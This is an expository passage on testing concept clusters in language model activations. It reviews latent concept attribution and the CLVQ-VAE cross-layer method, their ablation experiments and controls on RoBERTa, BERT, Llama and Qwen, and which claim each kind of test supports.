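Latent concept attribution is an early example of testing clusters by removing them. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) used Ward's method to group activation vectors from a task's training texts into 400 or 600 clusters. For a new text, they used an attribution method to find the most important tokens and a classifier to assign each of those tokens' vectors to a cluster. They then used the members of those clusters to explain the model's answer.

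To test the explanation, they subtracted the cluster's centroid from the final-layer vector of a special token that the model uses to classify the text. As a control, they subtracted five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results. The results below are for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on film reviews, toxic comments and MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another:

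| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy after removal | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The centroids point in directions that affect the answer, but this doesn't show that the clusters capture anything more specific than the answer. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from positive reviews or almost entirely from negative ones. Subtracting such a centroid is therefore much like subtracting the average vector for the predicted class. A stricter control would subtract the centroid of a different cluster from the same class. If that changed just as many answers, this test would not support the finer distinctions between clusters.

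Subtraction may also erase most of the vector. On the sentiment task, the most important token in the last layer is the classification token, so its vector probably resembles the centroid of its cluster. Subtracting the centroid could leave a vector close to zero, and the model might then give nearly every review the same answer. If half the reviews were positive, about half the answers would change, which is close to the reported 44%.

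Random vectors are a weak control, as they were in Kowal and colleagues' test of visual concepts. RoBERTa's vectors have 768 numbers, so a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the direction that determines the model's answer. Subtracting a random vector therefore barely moves the activation along that direction.

### The 2025 cross-layer study

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses latent concept attribution as a baseline for a new method, CLVQ-VAE. This auxiliary model assigns each activation in one layer to one of 400 learned vectors and uses the result to reconstruct activations in a later layer. Tokens whose activations are assigned to the same vector form a group.

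The researchers removed a concept by projection instead of subtraction:

x′ = x − (x · z / ‖z‖²) z

Here x is the vector for the whole text and z is the learned vector or centroid for its most important token. Projection removes exactly as much of z's direction as x contains. They then measured the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the correct label from unedited vectors. These are the results for film reviews:

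| Model | No removal | Random direction | Cluster centroid | CLVQ-VAE vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.7% | 5.9% |
| BERT | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.5% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.3% | 87.5% | 67.4% | 61.1% |

CLVQ-VAE produced the lowest accuracy in five of the 12 combinations of four models and three data sets. Clustering produced the lowest in three, and variants of CLVQ-VAE and sparse autoencoders did so in the other four.

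The 5.9% result is hard to interpret, even though it looks like the strongest. Without any information about sentiment, a probe should be right about half the time on a balanced two-class task. A probe that is right only 5.9% of the time almost always chooses the wrong class, so the edited vectors still contain almost all the information about the label.

Removing a direction can reverse a probe's outputs without erasing the distinction between the classes. Suppose a probe classifies a vector as positive when its first number is more than twice its second. It classifies (3, 1) as positive and (−3, −1) as negative. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both classifications flip, but the second number still distinguishes the classes.

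The experiment also measures the probe's accuracy, not the language model's output, because the researchers did not run the edited vectors through the model's remaining layers. For Llama and Qwen, the text vector was an average over all tokens, and these models do not use that average to choose the next token. The results therefore show which directions a probe needs to recover the label, but are only indirect evidence about the model's decisions.

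Garg and colleagues also tested more directly whether the groups help people. Fourteen annotators saw only word clouds made from 19 reviews and tried to guess the sentiment that a RoBERTa-style model had predicted for each review. They matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's groups and 54% of the time with clusters. Guessing at random would give about 50%. The sample was small, but it included reviews that the model had classified wrongly, so annotators could not succeed just by recognising the correct answer.

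### When edited activations are unnatural

A common objection to all these interventions is that the edited activations may be unlike any the model normally produces. The output could then change for that reason alone, even if the model never uses the groups. Edits can also activate otherwise inactive parts of the network, which makes an unused direction look important.

Replacing each vector with its group's centroid is risky because the centroid may not resemble any real example. *The Laplacian K-modes algorithm for clustering* (2014) found that some k-means centroids of handwritten digits were blurry mixtures of different digits, in regions with few real examples. Using the group's medoid, which is an actual member of the group, avoids this problem.

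Swaps use real activations, but a partial swap can combine them in impossible ways. In the two-pixel network, replacing neuron A's value in picture 3 with its value from picture 1 gives (0.70, 0.80, 0.50, 0). Like the centroid of all four pictures, this vector has both A and B active, which no picture can cause. To detect such cases, a researcher can measure the distance from each edited vector to its nearest real one and compare it with the usual distance between real neighbours. The shift between centroids in the four-vector example passes this check because every shifted vector is identical to a real one.

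Another control is to make an edit that is equally unusual but should not affect the output in the same way. Garg and colleagues removed other learned vectors from each text and found that removing the selected vector reduced accuracy more in eight of nine settings. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing the other vectors reduced the probe's accuracy from 87.8% to about 62%, a much larger drop than removing a random direction caused. Removing the selected cluster centroid gave almost the same accuracy, 62.7%, so the centroid's effect in that setting may depend little on choosing the right cluster.

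### Which claim each test supports

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The groups reappear with new seeds and samples | The grouping is reproducible |
| The groups are tighter than in Gaussian data with the same covariance | The activations have structure beyond their mean and covariance |
| The groups are clearer than in untrained copies | Training created or strengthened them |
| On new inputs, the groups predict more than the predicted class or an equally small alternative | Group membership carries extra information about the output |
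| Replacing activations with centroids leaves the output unchanged | Differences within groups have little effect on the inputs tested |
| Moving an activation between groups changes the output, and realistic swaps within groups do not | The model uses this distinction at this layer, on these inputs |
| Removing a group's direction changes the model's output more than removing comparable directions | That direction affects the output, whether or not the group's label describes it correctly |
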